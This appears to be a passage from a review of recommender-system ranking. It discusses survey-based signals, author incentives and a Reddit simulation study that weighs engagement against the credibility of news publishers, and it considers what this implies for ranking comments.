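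Platforms can use surveys as an alternative to engagement, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers. One platform reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically only about 0.2. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, the top 1% of items by predicted answer would average only 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in people's actual answers. But a single person's answer is noisy, so the predictions may match average opinion better than this suggests.

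A company's preferences can also shape its survey questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a company can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify demoting content it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. A high score from a model based on users' survey answers therefore partly reflects the company's choice of question.

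The review has little evidence about authors. The long-running experiments with chronological feeds, for example, measured only how viewers responded. But Iyer told Hendrix that many publishers had complained to Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of. These complaints are anecdotal, but they come from people whose income depended on the ranking. They suggest that professional authors adapt when a ranking applies to everyone.

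### What quality costs on Reddit

*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) estimates how much engagement a platform would lose by promoting credible news. It uses pre-2018 data from Reddit's largest politics community, where people post and discuss news articles. Engagement is measured as the number of articles a person comments on.

Reddit had published its ranking code, so Moehring could calculate each post's score and find pairs with almost identical scores. Which post in a pair ranked first was therefore close to random. Moving from second place to first increased a post's new comments by 43.6%.

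Moehring combined this estimate with people's commenting histories to model whether each person would see a post and then comment on it. Moehring then used the model to simulate different orders for the top 25 posts, measuring credibility by an outside rating of each publisher.

| Simulated ranking | Engagement compared with Reddit's order | Share of engagement with highly credible publishers |
|---|---|---|
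| Reddit's order | n/a | 79.0% |
| Predicted engagement, same order for everyone | +20.8% | 79.9% |
| Predicted engagement, personalised | +22.8% | 79.0% |
| Predicted engagement with credible publishers, personalised | +16.6% | 90.0% |

Ranking by predicted engagement barely changed the average credibility of the news people engaged with, but personalisation widened the differences between people. The share of engagement that went to credible news fell for 41.3% of users, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. The declines were largest among people who already engaged with less credible publishers. Engagement also became less politically diverse for 71.4% of users.

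Moehring then tested compromises between engagement and credibility:

score = chance that the reader comments × weight

The weight is 1 for a highly credible publisher and 1 − λ for any other. If λ is 0.2, a post from a less credible publisher must be over 25% more likely to draw a comment than a post from a highly credible publisher to rank above it. The ranking maximises engagement when λ is 0 and counts only engagement with highly credible publishers when λ is 1.

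Setting λ to 1 reduced engagement by 5.0% compared with the personalised engagement ranking. A compromise that reduced engagement by only 2.0% still raised the average credible share by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain. The first increases in λ reduce engagement only slightly because they mostly swap posts with similar chances of drawing a comment.

In the simulations, the share of negative comments rose only from about 51.2% to 51.4% under both engagement rankings. Since people commented on over 20% more articles, the number of negative comments would still have risen considerably. In the model, tone depends only on the person and the article, so the results leave out the influence of other people's comments.

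These are predictions rather than results from a live test. Moehring modelled only people who had commented on at least 25 articles in the sample, and assumed they would keep the same tastes under a new ranking. The study did not measure retention, so it cannot show whether the lost engagement would return later, as it did at YouTube.

Some of this probably carries over to comments. Comments placed higher also get more attention, and a small weight on quality should reduce engagement only slightly when many comments in a thread are about equally likely to draw a response. A platform should also check how a new comment ranking affects different groups of readers, since large changes in opposite directions can leave the average stable.

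It is less certain that ranking comments by quality would also cause only a small loss of engagement. Moehring's credibility ratings came from outside the platform and applied to whole publishers, so nobody could raise a post's rating by rewording it. Commenters can reword a comment to raise its predicted quality without making it better. If they do, the platform would give up the same engagement for a smaller improvement in the discussion.
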